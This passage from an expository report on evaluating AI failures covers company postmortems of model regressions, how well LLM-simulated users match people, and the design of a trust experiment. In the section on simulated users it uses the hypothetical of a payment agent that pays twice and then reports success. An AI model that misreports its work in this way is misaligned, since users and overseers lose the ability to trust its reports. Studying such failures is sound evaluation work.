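The expert testers were right in this case, but OpenAI doesn't say how often such misgivings turn out to be unfounded. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't tell how much weight to give the next tester who thinks a model feels off. OpenAI has since said it will block releases based on such judgements even when the A/B test looks good. That policy will probably catch more failures but also delay some harmless updates.

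### Claude's intermittent faults

The first users to try the GPT-4o update liked it, but users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of real faults for weeks before the company confirmed them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could make a model discard the most probable next word.

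The first bug began on 5 August 2025 and initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and two days later it peaked at 16 per cent. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. To see why, suppose users complain about 1 in 1,000 normal answers and 1 in 50 degraded ones. With 0.8 per cent of answers degraded, complaints rise from 100 to about 115 per 100,000 answers, which is easy to mistake for the usual variation. With 16 per cent degraded, they rise to about 404.

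The share of requests affected is also a poor measure of how many people a bug reaches. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Their next messages were then likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

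Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it would get full marks on a test that checks only the final result, but the user has to wait and may lose confidence while watching. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong.

A second series of complaints, in spring 2026, had different causes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three changes to the product:

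| Change | Why tests gave little warning | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Tests showed a slight loss of intelligence, which Anthropic judged worth the faster answers | 7 April |
| 26 March: a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and unrelated experiments hid it from staff | 10 April |
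| 16 April: an instruction to write less | The first set of evaluations found no decline, but one in a broader set later found a drop of 3 per cent | 20 April |

The changes need different remedies. More varied tests could have caught the instruction to write less. To catch the bug, testers would have had to leave a session alone for an hour and then return to it, which users do but automated tests rarely do. The tests had measured the effect of the cut in reasoning, but Anthropic misjudged how much that effect mattered to users. Accuracy tests cannot measure this kind of perceived utility.

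Both companies were explaining their own mistakes to customers, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Their admissions that evaluations missed the problems are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but their assurances that everything is now fixed deserve more caution. Companies are also more likely to publish such accounts when complaints turn out to be justified, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often users complain about a decline that didn't happen.

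### Complaints, ratings and cancellations

Complaints are therefore better for discovering a failure than for measuring it. A detailed, repeatable example can prove that a fault exists even if only one person sends it, and Anthropic credits users who sent such examples with helping it find the faults in Claude Code. Vague posts are less useful, even in large numbers, because people who have read that a model has got worse may blame the supposed decline for ordinary errors they would previously have ignored. In signal detection terms, their threshold has fallen, so complaints can increase even if the model hasn't changed.

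Thumbs ratings are attached to particular answers, which makes them easier to investigate. But they mostly measure whether the user liked the answer at the time. A user who believes a wrong answer may give it a thumbs-up, and she is unlikely to change the rating if she discovers the error a week later.

Cancelling a subscription means giving up access to the product, so it is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than a rating. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users of Claude Code said they had cancelled because of the problems that spring, and that some remained distrustful after Anthropic had explained them. However, this doesn't give a cancellation rate, and people who announce a cancellation online are hardly typical. Users may also leave because a competitor has improved. One angry user pointed out that Anthropic had published its explanation on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

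A user's decision to stay is even harder to interpret than a decision to leave. After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, it added notices explaining how to raise it again, but most users left the setting alone. This is weak evidence that they approved, because complaints continued until the company reversed the change. Some users may not have noticed the setting, and others may not have connected it with the worse answers.

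Companies could get much better evidence from accidents like the routing bug. Users didn't choose which server handled their requests, so chance largely determined who received degraded answers, as in a randomised experiment. Anthropic could compare how often affected and unaffected users came back over the next month, and how many cancelled. Heavy users were more likely to be affected because they sent more requests, so Anthropic would have to compare people who had used Claude equally often. The comparison would need only records of routing and later use, so nobody would have to read users' conversations.

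## Simulated users and how well they match people

Developers can compare users who got degraded answers with users who didn't only if people already use the product. Before release, they often test an assistant on simulated users played by language models, which can also rate the system in a user's place. These models are cheap and always available, but testers can't assume that they react as people do. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients got better results than real people did.

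### Building a simulated user

A simulated user is mostly a set of written instructions. For someone who wants an agent to repay a friend for dinner, a tester might write:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Repay Priya for last night's dinner |
| Profile | Aged 58, banks online every week, writes short messages without greetings |
| Private information | Her share was £30, but she has already given Priya £10 in cash |
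| Rule for replying | Answer the agent's questions, but mention the cash only once the agent proposes an amount |
| Rule for stopping | Stop when you believe Priya has the right amount, when you would give up, or after 15 messages |
| Rating prompt | From what you saw, how useful was the agent, from 1 to 7? Would you let it make the next payment unchecked? |

The private information gives the agent something to find out, as it would have to with a real user, who seldom puts every detail in her first message. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe each step of the conversation with a formula:

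*y*ₜ ~ π(· | *I*, *S*, *H*ₜ₋₁)

The model π generates the user's next message, *y*ₜ, from her goal and private information (*I*), her style (*S*) and the conversation so far (*H*ₜ₋₁). The assistant replies, both messages are added to the history, and the process repeats until the stopping rule applies.

A model simulating a user tends to write like the assistant it was trained to be unless it is given a detailed profile. In the maths tutoring conversations that Dou and colleagues collected, people's messages averaged 15.5 words. A simulated user's messages averaged 87.6 words with a simple prompt and 23.5 with a profile.

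Some simulated users can do more than chat. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, built "digital twins" of real shoppers that could operate a shopping website. A twin made a plan, took one action, such as clicking or typing, read a simplified version of the resulting page and revised its plan. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also gave simulated users access to the files an agent had produced, because a user needs to open a file to tell whether it is finished. Each conversation ended when the simulated user chose to stop or had sent 30 messages.

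To study a robustness failure, a tester can put the same simulated user in two versions of a world. For example, a payment app might work normally in one version but return an error after the money has gone through in the other, so that an agent that tries again pays the recipient twice. Because replies from both the agent and the simulated user vary, the tester runs each version many times and compares the average results. The simulated user's instructions must not mention the error, or the simulated user will watch for a failure that a real user might miss. BACKDROP already has paired worlds of this kind, but its agents work alone from a fixed instruction, so a tester would have to add the simulated user.

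### Acting, rating and judging correctness

Suppose the agent does pay Priya twice and reports success. A real user who believes the report will probably stop there and give the agent a high rating. A model that has read the bank records will give it a low one. The model is right about the payment but wrong about the user. Testers therefore need to treat acting, rating and judging correctness as separate jobs:

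| Job | What the model should see | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as the user | Her instructions and the conversation | What people do in the same task |
| Predicting her rating | Only what she could see | People's ratings of the same conversations |
| Judging correctness | The full record, including hidden actions | The known right outcome |

Data from Dou and colleagues can be used to examine simulated users' acting and rating separately. In their study, 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants, about half for maths tutoring and half for writing documents such as emails and blog posts. People rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users and, in a separate role, rated the conversations.

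The researchers sorted the conversations for each task into 27 groups, by assistant and by difficulty or type of document. They compared average ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's ratings put the groups in the same order as people's ratings did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| What GPT-4o rated | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| People's own conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
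| Simulated conversations, with profiles | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Simulated conversations, without profiles | 0.61 | 0.55 |

For document writing, GPT-4o predicted ratings well when it read real conversations, so most of the disagreement in simulated conversations probably came from how it played the user. For tutoring, replacing people with profiled simulated users reduced agreement much less.

These correlations are encouraging but probably higher than a developer could expect with a new product. The researchers extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulated users then tried to reproduce, and a new product has no such conversations. Averages over groups also hide how much individuals disagree. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9 per cent of cases.

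A few weak assistants can also produce a high correlation, even if the test barely separates the good ones from each other. In document writing, people gave all the assistants similar ratings except for two small Phi-3 models. When Dou and colleagues later used simulated users to compare 18 assistants on this task, a Phi-3 model scored 5.57 out of 10 for the quality of the interaction, and the other 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10.

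### Retail customers in τ-bench

An agent's success with simulated customers may not predict its success with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Simulation* using τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. In its 115 retail tasks, a customer with written instructions asks an agent to, for example, return an order. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies include all the required information.

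GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and the researchers changed only the model playing the customer:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent therefore scored nearly nine points higher when the simulated customer changed. A developer who tested an old agent with one simulated customer and a new agent with another could mistake the effect of the customer for an improvement in the agent. The newer models may be better at playing customers, or the tasks may have been in their training data. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

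The researchers then recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and gave each of them four tasks. They had chosen 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs when it played both agent and customer. To measure how far success with people differed from success with simulated customers, they used a *calibration error*:

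*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and *w*ᵢ is the share of people's attempts that were at that level. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, and their average is 25.9. The error over all six levels was smaller:

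| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Comparing only the overall averages would have hidden most of this. The simulated success rates rise from 0 to 100 per cent in equal steps, so they average 50 per cent, almost the same as the 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English. The simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and the errors cancelled out.

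Some of the calibration error would appear even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people. The researchers sorted tasks by their results in five runs and then used the same results as the simulated success rates. But a task that fails five times may still succeed on the sixth attempt. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, those with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14 per cent of the time in further runs. Averaged over the six levels, this effect alone would produce an error of about 8.6 points. The figure of 15.1 therefore probably overstates how badly the simulated customers matched people.

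That problem doesn't explain why the error was so much larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, because both dialect groups did tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded less often with these speakers, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 33.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English (only 22 people) and 52.1 per cent for speakers of Standard American English. The study recruited Black speakers of one dialect and White speakers of the other, so it can't establish that dialect itself caused the difference. But a developer who had tested only with the simulated customers would not have known that the agent served one group worse.

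The simulated customers were also more polite, using expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 per cent of their messages, compared with 19.9 per cent for people. They asked questions roughly twice as often. Telling them to be less polite improved the match for some of the worst-matched groups.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent of the simulated conversations but in only 24.5 per cent of those with people, where the user was usually at fault. A team that relied on the simulation would work on how the agent carries out clear requests and do too little to help people who misread or omit something.

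The human participants were also playing a role, since they were following instructions about orders that weren't theirs. Someone returning her own shoes might take more care. The study used one agent, one kind of shop and only English, so its error figures don't transfer to other products.

### Shoppers and their digital twins

τ-bench scores success automatically, so it can't test how well simulated users predict ratings. Sun and colleagues compared ratings directly. They had 40 people do two shopping tasks each with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, such as finding a monitor for up to $400. They built a digital twin of each person from a survey of demographics, shopping habits and personality. The twins, run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repeated the tasks and answered the same questions about the experience.

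People and twins exchanged a similar number of messages with Rufus and mostly agreed on whether to buy. The agreement on buying means little, because every participant bought something and a program that always bought would have matched them perfectly. A person and a twin chose the same product in only 1.3 per cent of cases. Twins opened more recommended products, an average of 1.9 compared with 1.2 for people.

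The twins were less satisfied with what they had chosen, averaging 3.97 out of 5 compared with 4.5 for people. Ratings of trust, helpfulness and enjoyment did not differ significantly, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that people reported more trust than the twins. They also don't show that the twins' trust matched people's, since a study of 40 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people or twins more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search.

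In Sun and colleagues' survey results, the twins reported less satisfaction than people did and about the same helpfulness. The paper's conclusion says instead that language models, as judges, overestimated both, though the judges in this study were the twins. The conclusion gives no figures for an overestimate, so the survey results are the better evidence. Lowering the twins' satisfaction ratings to correct for the reported overestimate would move them further from people's.

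In their written comments, some people expressed frustration, for example because Rufus had got their gender wrong and suggested unsuitable clothes. The twins rarely mentioned frustration and mostly praised how efficiently Rufus organised information. This is a more serious problem for measuring trust erosion, because if simulated users don't report frustration at a failure that irritates people, a test based on them will record no loss of perceived utility.

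### Repeating Rel-A.I. with language models

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated reliance with the 15 published reliance rates from *Rel-A.I.*, the game in which people decided whether to rely on an agent after seeing only the opening words of its answer. The rates cover five subjects and three levels of expressed confidence. In the main comparison, four language models chose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up, labelled A and B. Wang and Hu averaged the probability each model assigned to relying over both orders of the options.

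The study scored the models on how closely they matched people's reliance rates and the differences in those rates between academic subjects. The two scores can be very different. When the agent sounded moderately confident, people relied on it for 58.5 per cent of maths questions and 49.6 per cent of law questions, a difference of 8.9 points. For Mistral Small, the rates were 35.0 and 23.7 per cent. Each rate was more than 20 points too low, but the difference of 11.3 points was close to the human one. The model got the direction of the difference wrong for algebra and philosophy. People relied on algebra answers 7.1 points more than on philosophy answers, while the model relied on them 17.3 points less.

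Mistral Small was still the best of the four, but it missed the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 points and the differences between subjects by 8.3. Wang and Hu estimated that two human samples of the original size would differ by only 3.5 points on the differences between subjects. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would give an error of 4.6 points, so a researcher would have estimated these differences more accurately without the simulation.

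Qwen 72B, the largest model tested, made some of the worst errors even though its reliance rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's. The correlation was high partly because both the model and people relied more on confident answers. But when the agent sounded certain about a law question, people relied on it 83.3 per cent of the time, while the model did so only 1.8 per cent of the time.

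Giving the models more varied personalities did not reliably help. In a separate test where models answered in words, adding personas to a small model, Phi 3.5 mini, reduced its error in reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

The study tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and leading commercial models might do better. Neither the individual choices from *Rel-A.I.* nor a list of which confidence phrase went with which question had been released, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. The 3.5-point figure comes from a statistical model that treats every choice as independent, rather than from a second group of people. The human data are also noisy, since they come from 50 people and only 8 of the 30 differences between subjects were clear. These problems make the exact errors uncertain,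 but they are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 80 points on confident answers about law.

### Personality and transparency in negotiations

Simulations can also mislead researchers about what influences users. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a parallel experiment on 290 people. Users negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager, or talked to an AI that had a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent with an unsuitable product. The researchers varied the AI's warmth, expertise, adaptability, ability to infer what the user was thinking, and transparency (sometimes showing its reasoning).

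In the simulations, users' extraversion and agreeableness affected the results at least as much as the AI's traits did. With real people, the AI's traits mattered much more, especially its transparency. A developer who had seen only the simulations might have adapted the AI to different personalities, even though having it show its reasoning would have helped users more.

The comparison between simulated users and people isn't entirely fair. The researchers instructed equal numbers of simulated users to be high or low in each personality trait, but only 25 of the 290 people were low in agreeableness, so an effect of that trait would be hard to detect among them. In addition, a language model scored the simulated conversations, while people rated their own in a survey. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the method of rating rather than from how the simulated users behaved.

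Language models may exaggerate whatever trait their instructions describe. Cohen and colleagues cite an attempt to repeat 156 psychology experiments with language models. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but made them two to three times as large. Such exaggeration is a particular risk in studies of trust. If a tester instructs a simulated user to lose trust easily and its ratings fall sharply after an error, the drop may reflect little more than the instruction.

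### Testing the measures of realism

Before relying on a simulated user, a tester would want to score its realism. Zhou and colleagues (not the *Rel-A.I.* team) tested such scores by deliberately breaking simulated users. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, games and other projects, and replayed each one with a normal simulated user and again with a faulty one. The ten faults included changing the user's goal, forgetting their requirements, stopping early, favouring one agent and approving broken work. A useful score should be lower for the faulty version.

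Of three earlier sets of measures, including one adapted from *SimulatorArena*, two detected six of the ten faults and one detected five. None detected favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked. Their combined scores were higher for groups of simulated users instructed to approve broken work than for normal groups.

Simulated users that stopped early scored higher than the normal ones on some of the researchers' own measures of group behaviour, even though they left before checking the work. The normal simulated users sent more messages than real people did, so stopping early made the conversation lengths more realistic.

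Simulated users also approve broken work when no fault has been deliberately introduced. In two replays of a real user's request for a YouTube channel logo and banner, one agent produced the image files, while the other produced only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The same simulated user called both results "perfect". In a robustness test, such leniency would hide the injected failure.

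Zhou and colleagues propose a new set of measures to test whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, behave like real users as a group, and individually keep the goals, requirements and character of the people they represent. The new set detected all ten faults, which is promising, but the same researchers chose both the faults and the measures, and a set counted as detecting a fault if any one of its measures did. Detecting a fault on average is also much easier than removing individual faulty conversations. When the threshold was strict enough to exclude 95 per cent of conversations with faults in the user's goal, requirements or character, the best measure kept only 10 per cent of the normal ones.

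The researchers then used the new measures to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions, and none was best on every measure. The one from *SimulatorArena* ranked nine agents most like real users did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67. If there were no ties, it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users as a group but ordered only 26 pairs correctly. The difference of four pairs is small, and the researchers used the same language model to interpret the reactions of both real and simulated users, which may have raised the agreement. Still, the results are a reason to check an agent ranking directly instead of judging it by how human the conversations seem.

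### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulated users are cheaper than human participants. For maths tutoring, Dou and colleagues spent $5.33 on each conversation with a person and 9 cents on each simulated one. A developer can run a simulation overnight on every new version of an agent. A tester can also erase a simulated user's memory, which is impossible with a person, so that the same user meets the clean and faulty versions without remembering the other.

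These advantages make simulation useful for finding failures early. If an agent pays Priya twice during a simulated conversation, testers can confirm it from the payment records, even if the simulated user was unrealistic. Testers can also use simulated users to check that an injected failure occurs, or to find confusing instructions before paying participants. But polite simulated users who state their requests clearly will miss many of the failures that vague or impatient people would cause, so finding no failures in simulation is a poor reason to skip testing with people.

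Testers can reasonably use simulated users to rank assistants when the assistants differ widely and researchers have already compared simulated with human rankings on similar tasks. The τ-bench results are a good reason to repeat the ranking with several models playing the user. If the order changes with the user model, the tester should report a tie or ask people.

The evidence does not support using simulated users to estimate how much trust or reliance falls after a failure. None of these studies introduced a failure and compared how much trust fell among people and among simulated users. The closest tests, of satisfaction and reliance, found errors large enough to hide the effects that many trust experiments report.

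Running more simulations doesn't solve this, because it reduces only random error. If a simulated reliance rate is wrong by *b* points on average, and single choices vary with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error with *n* independent choices is:

√(*b*² + σ²/*n*)

Suppose the simulated users' average is biased by *b* = 20 points and individual answers have a standard deviation σ of 50 points, the maximum for a yes-or-no choice. The typical error is 20.6 points with 100 simulated users and still 20.0 with 10,000. With 100 people who represent the intended users, *b* is 0 and the typical error is 5 points. Researchers can correct simulated ratings statistically, but they have to recruit some people to rate the same conditions.

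Simulated users are least suitable for finding out which groups a failure affects most. A model given the profile of an older speaker of African American Vernacular English may not write, misunderstand or give up as such a person would. In τ-bench, the simulation was least accurate for the speakers the agent served worst, so a developer who wants to know how well an agent works for them has to recruit them.

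## Running one evaluation from injected failure to result

Staff at an imaginary online shop use an AI assistant's one-sentence summaries of customers' messages to decide what to do, such as send a refund. Many customers make typing errors, and the shop wants to know how the resulting mistakes in the summaries affect what staff think of the assistant and how they use it. The shop's results are also imaginary, but a real evaluation could follow the same steps.

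### Real failures, rated for severity

The testers start with 2,000 correctly spelled messages that the assistant summarises correctly, so accuracy begins at 100 per cent and later errors are easier to attribute to typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) selects its test items in the same way. This selection leaves out messages the assistant gets wrong even without typos, so the shop should report those separately.

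Spelling research usually uses four kinds of edit, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) lists as insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition. These might turn "refund" into "reffund", "refnd", "refubd" and "reufnd" respectively. The testers apply the edits at random to 10 per cent of the words in each message, and then to 20 per cent. The assistant summarises 90 per cent of the messages correctly at the lower rate and 75 per cent at the higher one, which gives the testers 200 and 500 wrong summaries.

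Three experienced staff members who are not in the experiment then rate how much harm each wrong summary could do, much as a separate group did for Freel and colleagues. The raters see the original message but not the noise level. Describing a navy jumper as black might be a mild error, while saying that a customer is confirming an order when she is cancelling it might be a severe one.

At each noise level, the testers keep the mildest and most severe quarters of the errors. Dropping the middle half makes an effect of severity easier to detect, but the results no longer describe the assistant's typical failures. To measure the effect of typical failures, the shop would need another group that sees a random sample of all the errors.

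### Sets with equal accuracy

Each participant handles 20 messages in one of five groups:

| Group | Words with typos | Wrong summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None | 100% |
| Low noise, mild errors | 10% | 2 | 90% |
| Low noise, severe errors | 10% | 2 | 90% |
| High noise, mild errors | 20% | 5 | 75% |
| High noise, severe errors | 20% | 5 | 75% |

The testers make 25 different sets of messages for each group. They use each error they kept exactly once, so no result depends on a few memorable mistakes. They also match the sets for message length, since long messages are more work to check.

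Participants are randomly assigned to a group, a set, and either early errors (messages 4 to 10) or late errors (messages 14 to 20). The first three summaries are always correct. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak et al., 2021) recommends controlling participants' expectations at the start and describes experiments that did so by beginning with correct advice. It also cites research that treats 60 to 70 per cent accuracy as a threshold below which an experiment is more likely to study distrust, with the caveat that the threshold probably varies with the task.

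The clean group differs from the others in both its messages, which have no typos, and its summaries, which have no errors. Participants who see a badly spelled message may forgive the assistant for misreading it. A sixth group with misspelled messages and correct summaries would separate the effect of the typos from the effect of the errors. Comparing mild with severe errors doesn't require this extra group, since the mild and severe groups see equally misspelled messages.

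### Live systems, replays and written scenarios

The testers also have to choose how participants will meet the failures:

| Format | Control over the failures | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Live system | Low, because each person may see different errors | High |
| Replayed outputs | High, because testers choose from real outputs | Fairly high, but the system cannot respond to follow-up questions |
| Scripted AI | Very high, including stated confidence and timing | Depends on how closely the script resembles real errors |
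| Video | Very high | Limited, because participants only watch |
| Written scenario | Very high, and new versions are cheap | Lowest, because participants imagine the failure |

Replayed outputs suit the shop because staff don't converse with the assistant and because a live system would not reliably make exactly two mild errors. A chatbot would be harder to replay, since its next answer depends on what the user types.

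Researchers often use more controlled formats. Only seven of the papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed used a working prototype, and *AI Apology* (2024) found that most studies of apologies by physical robots used virtual versions, videos or text. Written scenarios make it easy to vary several things at once. For example, *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) used 32 versions of one scenario.

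People's answers about an imaginary situation can be a poor guide to their behaviour. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, studied 769 Hungarians who rated how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions, then received a real request nine months later. The correlation between stated willingness and donating was only 0.28, and although 62 per cent consented, only 21 per cent completed the donation. Downloading and uploading the data was hard work, so the gap may be smaller for an easy task such as accepting a summary.

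Online experiments have a similar trade-off. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) notes that they reach a larger and more varied group of people but can lose subtler parts of an interaction. It suggests using online results to decide which experiments to repeat in person. The shop could likewise test its main finding on a few staff using the live assistant.

### What each participant does

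Participants have customer-service experience and do the task online. For each message they see the summary, may open the original, and choose an action. They don't learn whether the summary was right, because that would reveal errors they had missed. Vereschak and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the quantitative studies they reviewed in this area did give immediate feedback.

| Outcome | How the testers record it |
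|---|---|
| Detection | A "report a problem" button, available throughout, which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate |
| Trust | Three statements rated from 1 to 7 after messages 3, 10 and 20 |
| Perceived utility | A rating from 1 to 7 of the assistant's usefulness after message 20 |
| Reliance | The share of five further summaries, all correct, that the participant acts on without opening the message |
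| Semantic disagreement | The participant compares summaries with the original messages at the very end, and testers compare her verdicts with the scorer's |

Testers measure trust before the reliance test so that they can see whether it predicts what participants do next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly compares trust after one problem with reliance on the next. The comparison of summaries with messages comes last because it would draw participants' attention to errors they had missed.

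### Money, attention and protection from harm

Participants need to have something at stake. Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed had real consequences, such as money or a forced wait. Imaginary danger may not be convincing; participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) combined performance-related pay with a story in which the disease participants had to diagnose was either mild or life-threatening.

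In the shop's experiment, each participant receives a fixed fee and a £3 bonus that can grow or shrink. Each correct action adds 5p. Acting on a mild error subtracts 5p, acting on a severe one subtracts 50p, and opening a message subtracts 3p to represent the time it takes. Participants know these amounts but not how often the assistant makes errors.

The payments also let researchers judge whether a fall in reliance is sensible. Suppose opening a message always leads to the right action. In the low-noise group with severe errors, opening every message avoids an average loss of 0.1 × 55p = 5.5p, which is more than the 3p it costs. In the high-noise group with mild errors, it avoids only 0.25 × 10p = 2.5p. Participants who see severe errors should therefore open every message, and those who see mild errors should open none.

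Attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, identify people who click without reading. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (2026) describes a procedure with the attention check among the final questions. Placing the check before the first error and excluding people only on that basis is safer, because a bad assistant may make people careless, and a later check could then exclude more people from some groups than from others. The procedure also includes a question about how severe the error seemed, which is worth copying because participants may disagree with the staff about severity.

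Before recruiting anyone, the testers preregister the experiment by publishing a dated plan with the sample size, exclusions, main outcome and analysis. They name perceived utility as the main outcome to limit false positives. If failures affected none of the five outcomes, testing each at the 5 per cent level would give about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests were independent.

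Before finalizing the plan, the testers can pilot the questions on simulated participants. They can then examine the participants' reasoning, as in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), to check whether different demographic groups would interpret a question as intended.

The consent form says that the assistant may make mistakes but not when. A debriefing explains the evaluation's purpose and lists the errors each person saw. *A race to belief* (2025) gave participants a similar explanation with further material on AI ethics, and anonymised the data immediately. The shop should also remove customers' personal details and distressing messages, prevent any action from reaching a real customer, and let participants leave without losing their fee. Managers should never see individual results for the shop's own staff.

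### How many people to recruit

The number of participants the shop needs depends on the smallest effect it wants to detect. The *standardised effect*, Δ, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a Δ of 0.3 is a difference of 0.36 points. *Power* is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

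For 80 per cent power and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives:

people per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 / Δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Detecting an effect of 0.3 takes 15.7 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group and 875 across the five groups. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, rounds 15.7 up to 16 to make the formula easier to remember, and warns that it is only a rough approximation.

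Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting an effect of 0.15 would take about 700 per group. Testing whether severity matters more when errors come late would also take about 700 per group, if the shop wants to detect a difference of 0.3 between the early and late effects. That test compares two differences, and each average in it comes from only half a group. The shop can therefore estimate this interaction but should not expect a firm answer.

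For yes-or-no outcomes, Lehr replaces the variance with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the two rates. Detecting a difference between 35 and 45 per cent takes 384 people per group. The shop's reliance measure should need fewer people because each person makes five choices. It should still need more than a fifth as many, because a cautious person will tend to open every message.

The formula does not determine which effect is worth detecting. The shop might choose 0.3 because a smaller loss would not change its decision to use the assistant. It might also have money for only 875 people, and *Sample Size Justification* lists limited resources as one possible reason for a sample size.

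### Mixed-effects models

A simple comparison of averages treats every rating as independent. But each participant rates trust three times, and a trusting person will tend to give three high ratings. About seven people also see each set, and some sets will do more damage than others. A *mixed-effects model* estimates the average effects together with these differences between people and between items. For the two groups at one noise level, the testers could use:

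*T*ᵢₖ = β₀ + (β₁ + β₂*S*ᵢ + *w*ₛ)*F*ᵢₖ + *u*ᵢ + εᵢₖ

- *T*ᵢₖ is participant *i*'s trust at rating *k*.
- *F*ᵢₖ is 0 before the errors and 1 after them.
- *S*ᵢ is 1 if the errors are severe and 0 if they are mild.
- β₀ is average trust before the errors.
- β₁ is the average change after mild errors, and β₂ is the extra change after severe ones.
- *u*ᵢ is how much more or less trusting participant *i* is than average.
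- *w*ₛ is how far the effect of set *s* differs from the average for its kind.
- εᵢₖ is the remaining variation.

Suppose β₀ is 5.5, β₁ is −0.3 and β₂ is −0.6. A participant with a *u* of 0.5 starts with an expected trust of 6.0. If she then sees a set of severe errors with a *w* of −0.1, her expected trust falls by 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.0, to 5.0. The model can also include the participant's group, error position and message number, so that boredom isn't mistaken for an effect of the errors. If the shop had ratings after every message, it could use an interrupted time series instead.

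Differences between items are easy to overlook. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites Clark's 1973 argument that researchers should treat the materials in an experiment as a sample, because they usually want to draw conclusions about other materials of the same kind. Suppose the effects of sets of the same kind have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With only one mild and one severe set, this variation alone would give the comparison a typical error of √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28 points, however many people took part. With 25 sets of each kind, that error would fall to less than 0.06 points.

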